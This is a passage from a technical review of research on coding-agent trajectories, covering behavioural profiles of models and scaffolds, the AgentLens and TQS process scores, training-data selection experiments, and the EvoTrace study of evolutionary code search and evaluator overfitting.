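Three case studies avoid this second problem because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same scaffold, each solved the tasks in all five runs. On a task from ytmusicapi, a Python library for YouTube Music, Opus 5 averaged 67.2 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 11.6. Searching and reading accounted for 25.4 of Opus 5's actions and 4.6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. An agent with few reads may still have seen a lot of code, because reads vary in size. In the researchers' excerpts, Opus 5 limited a search to its first 20 results, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked for 800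 lines of a file at once.

The researchers call Opus 5's extra checks on another task "cautious", which fairly describes the pattern. Zhuo and Liu warn against both counting tool calls so mechanically that no behaviour is identified and reading an intention into every action.

### Recognising a system by its habits

Badertdinov and Golubev tested whether a system's habits are steady enough to recognise it on projects where it hasn't been observed. They split 413 Python projects into two halves and gave each of 111 configurations a profile on each half. Four of a profile's eight features describe how much the agent explores, reads, writes to non-test files and runs tests. The others describe how varied its actions are, how often it switches between kinds of action, whether it inspects its changes after the last write, and whether it stops without a passing test after that write. The profiles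 exclude solve rates, total actions, token counts and the names of the scaffold's tools.

The researchers compared profiles by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are two lists of eight numbers, and the result is highest when the features have the same proportions in both. For each profile from one half, they picked the most similar profile from the other. The two profiles belonged to the same configuration 85.1% of the time, against 0.9% for a random guess. The figure was 85.5% when they kept only the 107 configurations that shared one general-purpose scaffold, so differences between scaffolds alone do not explain the matches.

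The profiles might partly reflect the tasks each system was given. Splitting by project keeps the same code out of both halves, but it doesn't give every system the same mix of tasks. If one system had mostly faced tasks that need a lot of searching, both of its profiles would show a lot of searching and would match each other, even if its habits were the same as the other systems'. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge this and do not claim to have found task-independent signatures.

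A smaller test controls much better for differences between tasks. All 16 configurations attempted the same 111 tasks in five programming languages, and the researchers removed each task's average before comparing profiles. Using a different set of 12 features, they matched profiles from three languages with profiles from the other two and were right 90.3% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. Accuracy varied with the choice of languages and was 56.3% in the worst case.

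Oderinwale got a similar result from single runs on SWE-bench, attributing an unseen trajectory to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Accuracy hardly changed when the classifier was tested only on tasks it hadn't seen in training. But the agents used several different scaffolds, and agents whose scaffolds follow a set procedure were the easiest to identify. Agents using the Moatless scaffold, for instance, went straight from an edit to submission at 15.7 times the baseline rate.

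### How scaffolds and settings change the profile

The scaffold can change a model's behaviour considerably. In a general-purpose scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its recognised edits and 5.5% of its reads with the scaffold's own tools, and did most of the rest through the shell. In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, the same model used the built-in tools for 92.4% of edits and 90.5% of reads.

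Scaffolds also affect the order in which an agent works. Shu and colleagues compared Claude Code with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, when both ran Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The two solved similar shares of the tasks. In 49.6% of the Claude Code runs, the agent made at least five edits without first using a planning tool, compared with 0.4% of the OpenCode runs. Re-read churn was higher with OpenCode, at 43.6% compared with 16.9% for Claude Code.

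An agent's behaviour profile also depends on reasoning effort, even when the model and scaffold stay the same, so each profile describes one configuration, including its settings. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised reasoning effort for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from low to extra high, the average run grew from 31.3 actions to 54.4. Searching and reading accounted for more than half of the increase. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%, while the number of test runs barely changed.

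Zhao and colleagues tried to isolate what remains when the effects of task and scaffold are gone. They modelled each feature of a run as a sum:

feature = overall average + task effect + scaffold effect + model effect + remainder

They estimated how the task and scaffold affected each feature and subtracted those effects. Then they kept a feature only if it was stable across runs, it distinguished models in a similar way on different tasks, and differences between models accounted for at least 10% of its remaining variation. Of 318 features, 79 passed, some describing the agents' actions and others their choice of words.

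Some habits therefore seem to stay with a model, although a 10% threshold allows most of the variation to be between runs of the same model. The equation also assumes that a scaffold shifts every model by the same amount. This assumption could easily be wrong for a scaffold that a company built around its own models.

The habits that passed were only weakly related to how models describe themselves. Zhao and colleagues reduced the 79 features to six traits, such as "planful" and "energetic", and compared these with the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. The correlations averaged only 0.11 in absolute value, which is a good reason to study agents' logs, as researchers did with pupils, instead of asking the agents about themselves.

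### Why a profile does not rank workflows

None of these profiles shows that one way of working is better than another. The matched pairs were chosen so that both systems solved almost the same share of tasks, so the solve rate gives no reason to prefer either workflow. Opus 5's extra tests may have caught faults that the benchmark would have missed, or wasted time. A shorter run isn't always cheaper, since a single action can bring in 800 lines of code. Badertdinov and Golubev leave the link between profiles, cost and speed to later work.

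Comparing successful and failed runs doesn't show whether a behaviour causes success. Zhao and colleagues found that models which planned more solved more tasks, but newer models also planned more, and they differ from older ones in many other ways.

To find out whether a habit helps, researchers have to change it and run the agent again. Liu and colleagues came close to this with a monitor that built the graph during the run. When the monitor detected a long loop, it sent the agent a message suggesting a different approach. It could also block an agent from submitting a patch it hadn't validated. Among runs with such problems, resolution rates rose by 6.9% to 23.5%, depending on the model. But the monitor changed several things at once, including giving some agents another chance before they submitted, so the gain can't be credited to any one habit.

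## How does a scoring scheme grade a trace?

A profile describes how an agent works, but grading that work requires a standard to compare it with. The CTSiM researchers could measure pupils' models against an expert's. Nobody has written an expert trajectory for every SWE-bench task, and scoring against a single trajectory would penalise any agent that solved the task another way. AgentLens, a system by Sahoo and colleagues, instead merges several passing runs on a task into a map of routes that worked. It then scores other runs by how closely they follow the map and how orderly they are.

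*AgentLens*, by Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), is unrelated to Sahoo and colleagues' system of the same name. It gives coding agents 16 scenarios with a simulated user, who is either relaxed or mildly rude. LLM judges read each run and score it on five counts, including tool use and how pleasant the agent was to work with. The overall index is the plain average of those five scores and the result of formal checks such as tests. The system has no map of good routes, so the grade depends heavily on the judges. Sahoo and colleagues' system uses fixed rules and no language model, so the same run scored against the same map always gets the same grade.

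### Merging passing runs into a tree

AgentLens sorts an agent's actions into four phases:

- exploration, such as searching and reading files
- implementation, meaning edits to the source code
- verification, such as running tests or rereading a file after changing it
- orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning steps

The rules take account of what the agent has already edited, much as Liu and colleagues' rules do.

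Next, AgentLens builds a prefix tree acceptor, a structure that stores many sequences by merging their shared beginnings. For example, two agents might fix a bug in a function called `parse_date`. Both search for the function and read its file, but then one edits the function and runs the tests, while the other first writes a script that triggers the bug and then makes its edit. The tree has one shared path for the search and the read, then splits into two branches. If a third agent starts with the same two actions but then edits an unrelated file, it leaves the tree at its third step, which AgentLens reports as the point of divergence.

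Agents rarely type exactly the same command, so the system needs rules for which actions are equivalent. Two reads or edits count as the same if they concern the same function or class, or if their line ranges overlap by at least 30%. A search made with `grep` can match one made with `rg`, a different search tool, if their wording is similar enough.

Sahoo and colleagues applied this to 2,614 runs of the OpenHands scaffold with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A tree needs at least two passing runs, and they aimed to merge five. They report that 47 tasks qualified, with 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. The full set has 1,389 passing runs, 253 more than the qualifying set. Excluding 13 tasks with at most one pass each would remove at most 13 of these, so some other filter must have removed runs as well.

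No run is scored against a tree that contains it.

### Coverage, order, coherence and timing

Coverage is the share of the tree's actions that the run matches, in any order. A run that matches 12 of 15 actions scores 80. Because the count includes every branch, a run that follows one good route exactly still misses the actions that appear only on other branches.

Structural alignment also depends on order. It combines the share of the best-matching route that the run completes in order and the share of the run's actions that match something on the route. If a run completes all six actions on a route in order but takes eight actions in total, the shares are 1.00 and 0.75. Their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either share is low, is 0.86, or 86 out of 100.

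Coherence depends only on the sequence of phases:

coherence = (p + c) / (p + c + b) × (1 − r / T)

Here p is the number of moves forward, such as from exploration to implementation, c is the number of moves into orchestration, and b is the number of moves back to an earlier phase. The second part penalizes blind retries, in which the agent repeats much the same action without working out why it failed. In this part, r is the number of blind retries and T is the number of transitions between actions. A run with six moves forward, two back and four blind retries in 12 transitions scores 6/8 × 8/12 = 0.5.

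This formula penalizes ordinary debugging. An agent that goes back to read the code after a test fails counts as moving backwards, although going back is often the right thing to do.

For timing, AgentLens cuts the run into thirds and compares the mix of phases in each third with the mix in the tree:

timing = 1 − (D₁ + D₂ + D₃) / 3

Each D is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. An agent that runs tests at the start and explores at the end usually scores badly on this measure.

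### The formula for separating passes from failures

The paper has two formulas. The first, f, uses only the four signals:

f = 0.20 × alignment + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × (100 × coherence) + 0.35 × (100 × timing)

The paper gives a weak and a strong example of each signal. The weak examples are 27 for alignment, 20 for coverage, 0.51 for coherence and 0.38 for timing, which give f = 5.4 + 3 + 15.3 + 13.3 = 37. The strong examples are 86, 80, 1.00 and 0.92, in the same order, which give f = 91.4.

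Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights on a separate pilot set of 278 runs on 10 tasks. They tried combinations in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that best distinguished passes from failures. On the 1,815 main runs, f reached an AUROC of 0.766. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pass scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With a single cut-off, f classified 72.0% of runs correctly. Labelling every run a pass would have been correct for 62.6% of them, the share that passed.

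A simpler method, which compares each run with individual passing runs and keeps the best match, separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.805. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the tree because it can show where a run departed from the known approaches. On one task from astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the tree splits into two valid approaches at the eighth step. When an agent edited a third file at that step, AgentLens could point to the edit, while the simpler method gave only a similarity score.

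The significance tests are harder to interpret. The paper reports p = 0.0017 for f but no significant separation for any single signal, even though the signals' AUROCs range from 0.653 to 0.728. With 1,815 runs, AUROCs that far above 0.5 would be highly significant. The introduction attributes the same p-value to a pilot set, so these tests may come from a much smaller sample.

### The formula for grades

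The second formula, q, produces the grades, and it includes the test result:

q = P + 10 × O

O is 1 if the run passed and 0 if it failed. P is a weighted sum of five process measures: coverage, coherence, structural alignment, stage completeness and workflow similarity. The last two also describe the run's phases.

For example, a run with coverage of 30, coherence of 0.2, stage completeness of 0.75, workflow similarity of 0.4 and structural alignment of 25 gets 33.3 for its process part. If the patch passes the tests, q = 33.3 + 10 = 43.3. A passing run is a Lucky Pass below 47, Solid from 47 up to 70, and Ideal at 70 or above, so this run is a Lucky Pass. If it had failed the tests, q would be 33.3 and the grade would be Off-track, the lower of the two grades for failures. The higher one, Partial-fail, is for failed runs that stayed fairly close to a known route.

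Every passing run gets the same 10 points for its test result, so the result can't change the order of passing runs. A passing run therefore needs 37 process points to reach the cut-off of 47. Using q to measure how well process predicts success would be circular because q includes the test result, so the paper uses f instead.

### How many passes were lucky

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky. The Lucky share varied widely between models:

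| Model | Rank by pass rate | Rank by q | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate | Average q of passing runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 87.9% | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 86.8% | 67.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6 | 18.7% | 77.3% | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4 | 7 | 19.4% | 64.6% | 56.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 8 | 23.2% | 59.9% | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 5 | 15.3% | 45.9% | 58.3 |
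| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 4 | 7.6% | 42.9% | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 3 | 4.1% | 34.9% | 63.4 |

All eight models change rank, though the top two only swap places. GPT-4o rises the most, from last to third. Its average q covers only the tasks it solved, which might have been the easy ones, so Sahoo and colleagues also compared the models on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved at least once. The order by q stayed the same. When they included failed runs in the average, GPT-4o dropped to fourth, behind Opus 4.6. A user choosing an agent would probably care more about the average that includes failures, since GPT-4o failed about two-thirds of the time.

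A decision tree then sorted the Lucky Passes into five types:

| Type | Runs | What defines it | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A fix in at most eight steps, with no test | 34,000 |
| Brute force | 42 | Retries and loops until something works | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Signs of a partial fix that the tests accept | 162,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long, unfocused run | 1,377,000 |
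| Divergent but valid | 15 | A sound fix by a route outside the tree | 233,000 |

Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal runs, and GPT-4.1 produced all five of the excessively long ones. One of those long runs required a one-line change to Django. The relevant tests passed at step 43, but the agent continued for another 57 steps, rereading the same directories, and used 2.62 million tokens in total. A user who pays by the token has good reason to want to know about those extra steps, even if the patch is perfect.

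The "incomplete" label is weaker evidence, because AgentLens assigns it automatically when a run covers too little of the reference, and nobody inspected all 41 patches to confirm that something was missing. One task from requests, a Python library for web requests, suggests a different problem, which is that a run can pass without changing the library. Five passing runs on this task scored between 22 and 88. In the best, GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test and ran it. According to the paper, GPT-5.3-Codex passed after only writing a script to reproduce the fault, and GPT-4.1 passed after 34 steps of searching and reading without any edit.

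SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests are supposed to fail on unchanged code. Either the parser missed an edit in these two runs and the process grade is wrong, or the task's tests can pass without an edit and the pass is wrong. This task supplied 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes, more than any other, so the explanation noticeably affects the total. The paper treats the cases as weak processes, but I would want someone to check the patches before accepting that.

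### The circularity objection

The reference trees come from runs that passed, and the weights in f are those that best predicted passing in the pilot. The score therefore partly measures how much a run resembles successful runs, and Sahoo and colleagues use it to argue that some passing runs are poor. The Lucky cut-off of 46.4 also comes from the pilot, where it best separated passes from failures. The cut-off of 70 between Solid and Ideal is a convention.

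A Lucky Pass is therefore roughly a pass that looks like a failure. If the score separated passes from failures perfectly, there would be no Lucky Passes. Each one may be a badly conducted run or a scoring error, and pass/fail data alone isn't enough to tell which.

Sahoo and colleagues reply that separating passes from failures is only a sanity check, and that the useful cases are the ones where process and outcome disagree. They also tested several ways in which the references could have distorted the results, using newly built trees that gave a baseline Lucky rate of 8.3%:

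- A model might benefit from having its own runs in the tree. When they removed each model's runs from the trees used to score it, quality scores changed by 2 points on average and the ranking stayed much the same. GPT-4o was third and Opus 4.6 sixth.
- Lucky Passes can themselves become part of a reference, and 30 of the 47 tasks had at least one. Without them in the trees, the Lucky rate rose from 8.3% to 9.2% and the ranking did not change.
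- Looser or stricter rules for matching actions left both the Lucky rate and the ranking unchanged.

In the pilot, shifting any one weight in f by 0.05 lowered AUROC by at most 0.006, so the ranking seems fairly stable. The exact Lucky rate is less stable, because rebuilding the trees changed it from 10.7% to 8.3%. None of these checks compares the grades with an independent judgement of the runs.

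The paper's human agreement figure doesn't provide that comparison either, because the raters labelled actions by phase, such as exploration or verification, and did not judge whether a run was well conducted. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions, and their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.933. AgentLens matched their consensus on 93.8% of the 192 actions that had one. This is good evidence that the phase labels are sound, although only eight of those actions were implementation.

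The paper describes Lucky Passes in terms of regression cycles, blind retries and missing verification, but the first two were more common in Ideal runs. Regression loops appeared in 47.6% of Ideal runs and 18.0% of Lucky ones, while the difference for blind retries was slight. The retries in Lucky runs were more wasteful, at 11.4 steps each time compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs. The paper flags 94.3% of Lucky Passes for missing verification, but its own breakdown shows that 65 of the 122 included some verification. The flag may mean that a run did less checking than its reference, which is a milder fault than doing none.

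### Sound routes that score badly

Because AgentLens merges several runs, it accepts more approaches than a comparison with a single expert solution would, but a tree of five runs can still leave out good ones. GPT-5.2-Codex used one of these on a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool. It found the relevant file, reproduced the fault, changed the order in which the code applied its filters, and tested the result. AgentLens gave the run a score of 37 and classed it as Lucky because it covered only 11.3% of the reference.

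Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and classify the run as divergent but valid. Leaving out all 15 such runs lowers the Lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4% and doesn't change how the models rank on it.

The paper also argues that the other signals protect most of the unusual runs. About 53% of passing runs had low structural alignment but high coherence and good timing, and these generally scored between 55 and 72. They avoided the Lucky label, but most fell short of Ideal. An agent can therefore lose a grade for taking a route the other agents didn't, even if its work was efficient. Adding more runs to the tree would help, but in the pilot, trees built from six or more runs often became too large to score.

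### Choosing runs to train on

One way to avoid this circularity is to test whether a process score is useful in practice, such as for choosing training data. Developers often train coding agents by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded runs, including any pointless steps. If process scores identify better runs, a model trained on high-scoring runs should turn out better than one trained on other passing runs. Sahoo and colleagues propose this experiment but haven't carried it out with AgentLens.

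Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, did so with a score of their own, called TQS. It has no reference tree, so it can score a run on a task that nobody else has attempted. It is a weighted average of seven measures, each between 0 and 1, and leaves out any measure that doesn't apply to the run:

TQS = Σ(weight × measure) / Σ(weight)

The table shows how it scored two passing runs on the same task from Pygments, a library that colours code for display. One took 36 steps and the other 73.

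| What earns a high score | Weight | 36-step run | 73-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output becomes less varied than at the start | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Actions match the type of action the agent announced | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| The agent touches fewer different files as the second half goes on | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| The agent switches between tools instead of repeating one | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
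| After an error, the agent changes its tool or files | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| No early stop, missing edit or repeated failure | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| The first successful edit comes 20–50% of the way through | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| TQS | | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Some of these are crude proxies. For example, tool output also becomes less varied when an agent is stuck in a loop, so Li and colleagues combine that measure with others.

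They set the weights by hand and used test results only to decide which measures to admit. They paired passing and failing runs on the same task, and a measure had to score the passing run higher in more than half the pairs without depending much on the run's length. Several plausible measures failed, including one that rewarded agents whose changes of direction led to focused progress, which scored the passing run higher in only 20.2% of pairs. Test results therefore influenced TQS too, though less directly than they influenced f.

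Li and colleagues started with 155,144 passing runs by a larger model and kept the 38,382 that met their limits, mainly on length. They picked sets of 1,024 runs in different ways, fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on each set, and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Runs used for training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.4% |
| Random passing runs | 24.8% |
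| Highest TQS | 27.6% |
| Highest TQS, with lengths matched to the random set | 27.0% |
| Lowest TQS | 21.8% |
| Shortest runs | 24.2% |
| Highest scores from an LLM judge, GPT-4o | 28.4% |

Selecting runs by process quality improved the trained agent in this experiment. Training on low-scoring runs made the agent worse than it was without training, even though all those runs had passed. Training on the shortest runs didn't help, and training on the length-matched set kept most of the improvement, so length explains little of the gain.

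The size of the gain is uncertain because Li and colleagues trained only one model on each set. Some of the gap between the highest-scoring and random sets, 14 tasks out of 500, may be chance. The 29-task gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring sets is more convincing. In preliminary trials with a 7-billion-parameter model, they found no stable difference between selection methods.

Removing parts of the score had surprisingly large effects. When the score left out whether actions match announced intentions, the model trained on the selected runs solved 23.0% of tasks, fewer than the original model or the one trained on randomly chosen runs. The measure may be essential, or results may vary a lot each time a model is trained. Repeating the training would help distinguish these explanations.

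The trained models reproduced some patterns in their training data. The model trained on high-scoring runs averaged 50.7 steps on the test tasks, compared with 57.6 for the model trained on random runs and 63.5 for the one trained on low-scoring runs. But the first model did not learn to respond well to errors. The runs it was trained on averaged 0.83 on that measure, while its own runs averaged 0.19, below the 0.27 of the model trained on random runs.

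Li and colleagues also compared scores with human judgement, which the AgentLens paper did not do. Five software-engineering students compared pairs of passing runs on the same task without seeing the scores. The researchers set aside 176 of the 900 pairs, on which verdicts changed with the order of presentation. On the remaining pairs, the students agreed with TQS 78.7% of the time. Only one student judged each pair, so the study can't show how often the students would have agreed with each other.

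Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same pairs, and some of its disagreements with TQS show what a structural score can miss. On a task from mypy, a type checker for Python, one agent traced a crash to a missing flag and fixed it in one line. TQS gave a higher score to another run that duplicated some code and left the underlying timing problem in place. On another task, two agents made the same one-line fix. One reproduced the fault, ran an existing test and added tests for edge cases, but the other, which only read the code, scored higher.

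An LLM judge can take such differences into account, but it has its own biases. In the training experiment, GPT-4o's selection did slightly better than TQS's, by four tasks. Li and colleagues estimate that judging the 38,382 eligible runs with GPT-4o would cost about $2,750, while TQS can score all 258,134 runs in the original collection, including failures, for less than a dollar in computing time.

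## What does the trace of an automated search reveal about the program it found?

AgentLens and TQS grade one agent's run from start to finish. An evolutionary code search instead produces a population of programs and discards most of them, and its users usually report only the best score.

A common test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The search looks for a program that outputs a good arrangement:

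1. It starts with a simple seed program, which goes into a pool.
2. A selection rule picks one or more parents from the pool.
3. A language model receives the parents' code and scores, often with other earlier programs, and writes a changed version.
4. An evaluator runs the new program, checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii.
5. The new program joins the pool with its score, weak programs drop out, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

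Selection rules vary. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, use a simple one that keeps the top 20% of the pool and picks parents in proportion to their scores:

Pr(x) = f(x) / Σ f(y)

Here f(x) is the score of candidate x, and the sum covers the candidates in the top 20%. If the two best candidates in a pool of ten score 0.9 and 0.6, the rule picks the first 60% of the time and the second 40%.

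Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this kind of search to improve on several known mathematical bounds. But a high score doesn't show what the search contributed. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, list four possible sources of a gain:

- a new algorithm
- better constants in an existing algorithm
- a new combination of ideas the model already knew
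- overfitting, where a program suits the evaluator's test cases but does worse on others

### What EvoTrace records

To tell these apart, Pelleriti and colleagues collected 121 runs in the EvoTrace dataset. The runs cover five language models and four search frameworks: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. Each run lasted 100 steps. Six of the 16 tasks are mathematical and call for Python programs. The other ten are C++ problems from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a programming competition that scores entries numerically. The runs produced 10,672 different programs from 18,400 calls to a model.

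For each run, EvoTrace stores:

- the full source code and score of every program, including rejected ones
- each program's parents and the operation that produced it
- the exact prompt the model saw, with any earlier programs or summaries in it
- the evaluator's output, errors and timings
- the settings and software needed to run the evaluator again

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues left out runs whose programs they could not rerun with the original evaluator. A log of scores would have shown when each search improved, but they needed the code and prompts to test why. Their software package, *EvoReplay*, reads these records, compares programs with their parents and reruns parts of the search.

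### Nine types of edit

The researchers read samples of edits and grouped them until no new types emerged. The examples below come from their runs.

| Type of edit | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers or settings only | A different cooling rate in a random search |
| Local refinement | A detail inside an existing routine | A bonus added to a scoring formula |
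| Architectural change | The core method | A formula replaces a trial of many graph sizes |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones | An extra way to alter a plan |
| Efficiency | Same output at lower cost | A partial sort replaces a full one |
| Bug fix | A fault | A check on whether a helper function succeeded |
| Pruning | A part disappears | The final phase of a search is gone |
| Refactor | Layout, with the same behaviour | A definition moves to an earlier line |
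| External dependency | An imported library | A program starts using JAX, a numerical library |

An LLM judge labelled all the edits and gave about two-thirds of them more than one label. To check the judge, the paper's first author labelled 200 edits from three runs without seeing the judge's labels. The average kappa across the nine types was 0.77, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the 200 edits. This is good agreement, but the only human rater had also drafted the list of types, so an outsider might apply the labels differently.

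Tuning was the most frequent type of edit. To find out which types helped most, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the odds that edits with a given label raised the score with the odds for edits without it. The odds ratio was 3.58 for external dependencies, 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural changes. They conclude that most of the search's effort goes into types of edit that are not the most useful.

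The figure for external dependencies is the least reliable of the three. It rests on 104 edits out of more than 10,000, and the researchers report that this is the one label on which the judge failed to agree with the human.

The gain from an edit also depends on how bad the parent program was. In the paper's example of an external dependency, the score rose by 0.991, but the replaced lines include the comment "Paste your original program here", so the parent was probably an empty template. The example of a refactor gained 9,248 points, although a refactor shouldn't change what a program does. The edit moved a type definition above the code that used it. C++ code generally won't compile if it uses a type before defining it, so the edit probably fixed a program that had scored nothing.

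Tuning looks more useful when edits are judged by progress towards the final program. Tuning edits were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general, and 1.27 times as common among the winning program's ancestors. The paper doesn't list architectural change as overrepresented in either group. A new method can greatly improve a weak parent program and still score far below the best program so far, while a small adjustment to that best program can set a new best score.

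### Dead ends and repeated code

The line of descent from the seed to the winning program is short. Its median length was six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems, in runs that typically produced about 100 programs. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that searches use most of their budget on branches that contribute nothing to the winner. This may overstate the waste, because a prompt can include programs from other branches, and these can give the model ideas without being ancestors of the winner.

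Models also often restored code that an earlier edit had deleted. One search worked on the Heilbronn problem, in which the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The program's cooling rate, which controls how quickly it stops accepting worse arrangements, was 0.99992. An edit changed this to 0.99988, and four steps later another edit restored the original line. The search then deleted the line and restored it again.

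In the median run, about 30% of added lines were counted as repeats of deleted lines, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. According to an appendix, the count includes lines that match apart from their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact copies may therefore be well below 30%, although the paper's main text describes the repeats as exact copies. Some of the rise is to be expected, because the number of deleted lines that a new line could match grows during a run.

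The way the model submits its edits also seems to matter. On one contest problem, 20% of the code lines that deepseek-reasoner changed were old lines with new numbers when it wrote only the differences from the parent program, compared with 2% when it rewrote the whole program each time. Some of the churn may therefore come from the framework's instructions rather than the model's tendencies.

### Replaying the prompt behind a new best score

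A new best program might be the result of luck, or the prompt might reliably lead to something just as good. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this by giving each of 36 saved prompts to a model ten more times. For the typical prompt, all the new programs ran and the evaluator accepted them, but none was identical to the original. Their median score was 0.76 times the original program's.

The researchers take this to mean that the gain is broadly reproducible, even though the program isn't. But 0.76 is a share of the total score, and the gain is the difference between the new program's score and its parent's. If the parent scored 0.90 and the new program 1.00, a replay that scored 0.76 would be worse than the parent. On one mathematical task, replays reached 0.96 of the original score, but the paper labels the pattern "parent-revert", which suggests that they fell back to the parent's score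 and reproduced none of the gain.

The paper also describes all 36 sampled cases as new best scores, but it shows one whose name marks it as neutral and another whose name marks it as a regression. Replays beat the regression by 11%, which isn't surprising. A clearer test would report each replay's score next to the parent's. EvoReplay can also change the model or remove the history from a prompt, so replay can test single steps.

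### How much is tuning?

To separate a new algorithm from better constants, Pelleriti and colleagues write a program as p = s(θ), where s is its structure and θ is its list of adjustable numbers. They then hold the structure fixed and look for the best score that tuning alone can reach:

tuning ceiling = max over θ of f(s(θ))

tuning gap = best score of the whole search − tuning ceiling

A large gap means the later steps found an improvement that tuning the earlier program's numbers could not have produced. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning would have done at least as well.

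For each program, a language model picks up to eight constants and suggests a range for each. The software then tries 24 combinations of values. It picks the first eight at random and the other 16 by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict which settings are worth trying next.

The researchers tuned 36 programs from the middle of runs. Tuning improved 22, left eight unchanged and lowered the scores of six, which is possible because the 24 combinations of settings might not include the original one. For 15 programs, they also compared the tuned score with the best score from the whole run, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one Heilbronn run, 100 steps of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning one program from the same run reached 0.886.

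With 24 evaluations, an ordinary tuning tool seems able to do nearly everything that the later steps of these runs did. But the search had already built the structures that the tool tuned, so evolution may still have been necessary. The paper doesn't explain why only 15 of the 36 programs have a comparison with the final score, and it reports the ceiling only for mathematical tasks. However, 24 tries may miss the best settings, in which case the true gap is even smaller.

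### Ideas the model already had

Sampling without evolution helps to test whether the model could already produce the necessary ideas. The researcher asks the model for many programs from the task description alone, without showing it any earlier attempts, and keeps the best. If this works as well as evolution, the evolutionary search probably added little.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A slightly more elaborate method, which shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat it on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some results could easily change with repeated runs.

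Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by giving both the same number of programs, which favours evolution because its prompts are longer. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that an evolved program took about six times as many tokens to generate as an independent sample. With equal token budgets, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It was 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where repeatedly improving a good program seems to help. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so its advantage might have grown with a larger budget.

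Saved prompts can also show that an idea came from a person. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing suggests putting larger circles near the centre and recommends a specific optimisation library. Gideoni and colleagues found that all three runs with this prompt matched the best published result for ShinkaEvolve, but only one of three did with a plainer prompt. Someone who saw only the final program might credit the search with the prompt writer's ideas.

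People also decide how to pose the problem. For one inequality, searches had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, simple methods and ShinkaEvolve both reached 0.3482.

### Overfitting to a public evaluator

AtCoder has public tests for each problem and private ones for judging. The searches used only the public scores. Pelleriti and colleagues then took each program that had set a new best public score, ran it on the private tests, and compared the final program with the seed.

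On problem ahc024, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved their programs' public scores. The private result, which is the one that counts in the contest, rose by 1,606 rating points (AtCoder's measure of contest performance) for OpenEvolve's program but fell by 1,610 for ShinkaEvolve's. ShinkaEvolve's user would have done better to submit the seed, but could not have known this from the public scores.

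The changes in private rating points on five of the problems show how uneven the results were:

| Problem | EvoX | GEPA | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ahc015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2,194 |
| ahc024 | 0 | no result | +1,606 | −1,610 |
| ahc026 | 0 | 0 | +1,735 | +10 |
| ahc027 | −45 | −489 | −69 | +30 |
| ahc046 | 0 | 0 | −1,995 | 0 |

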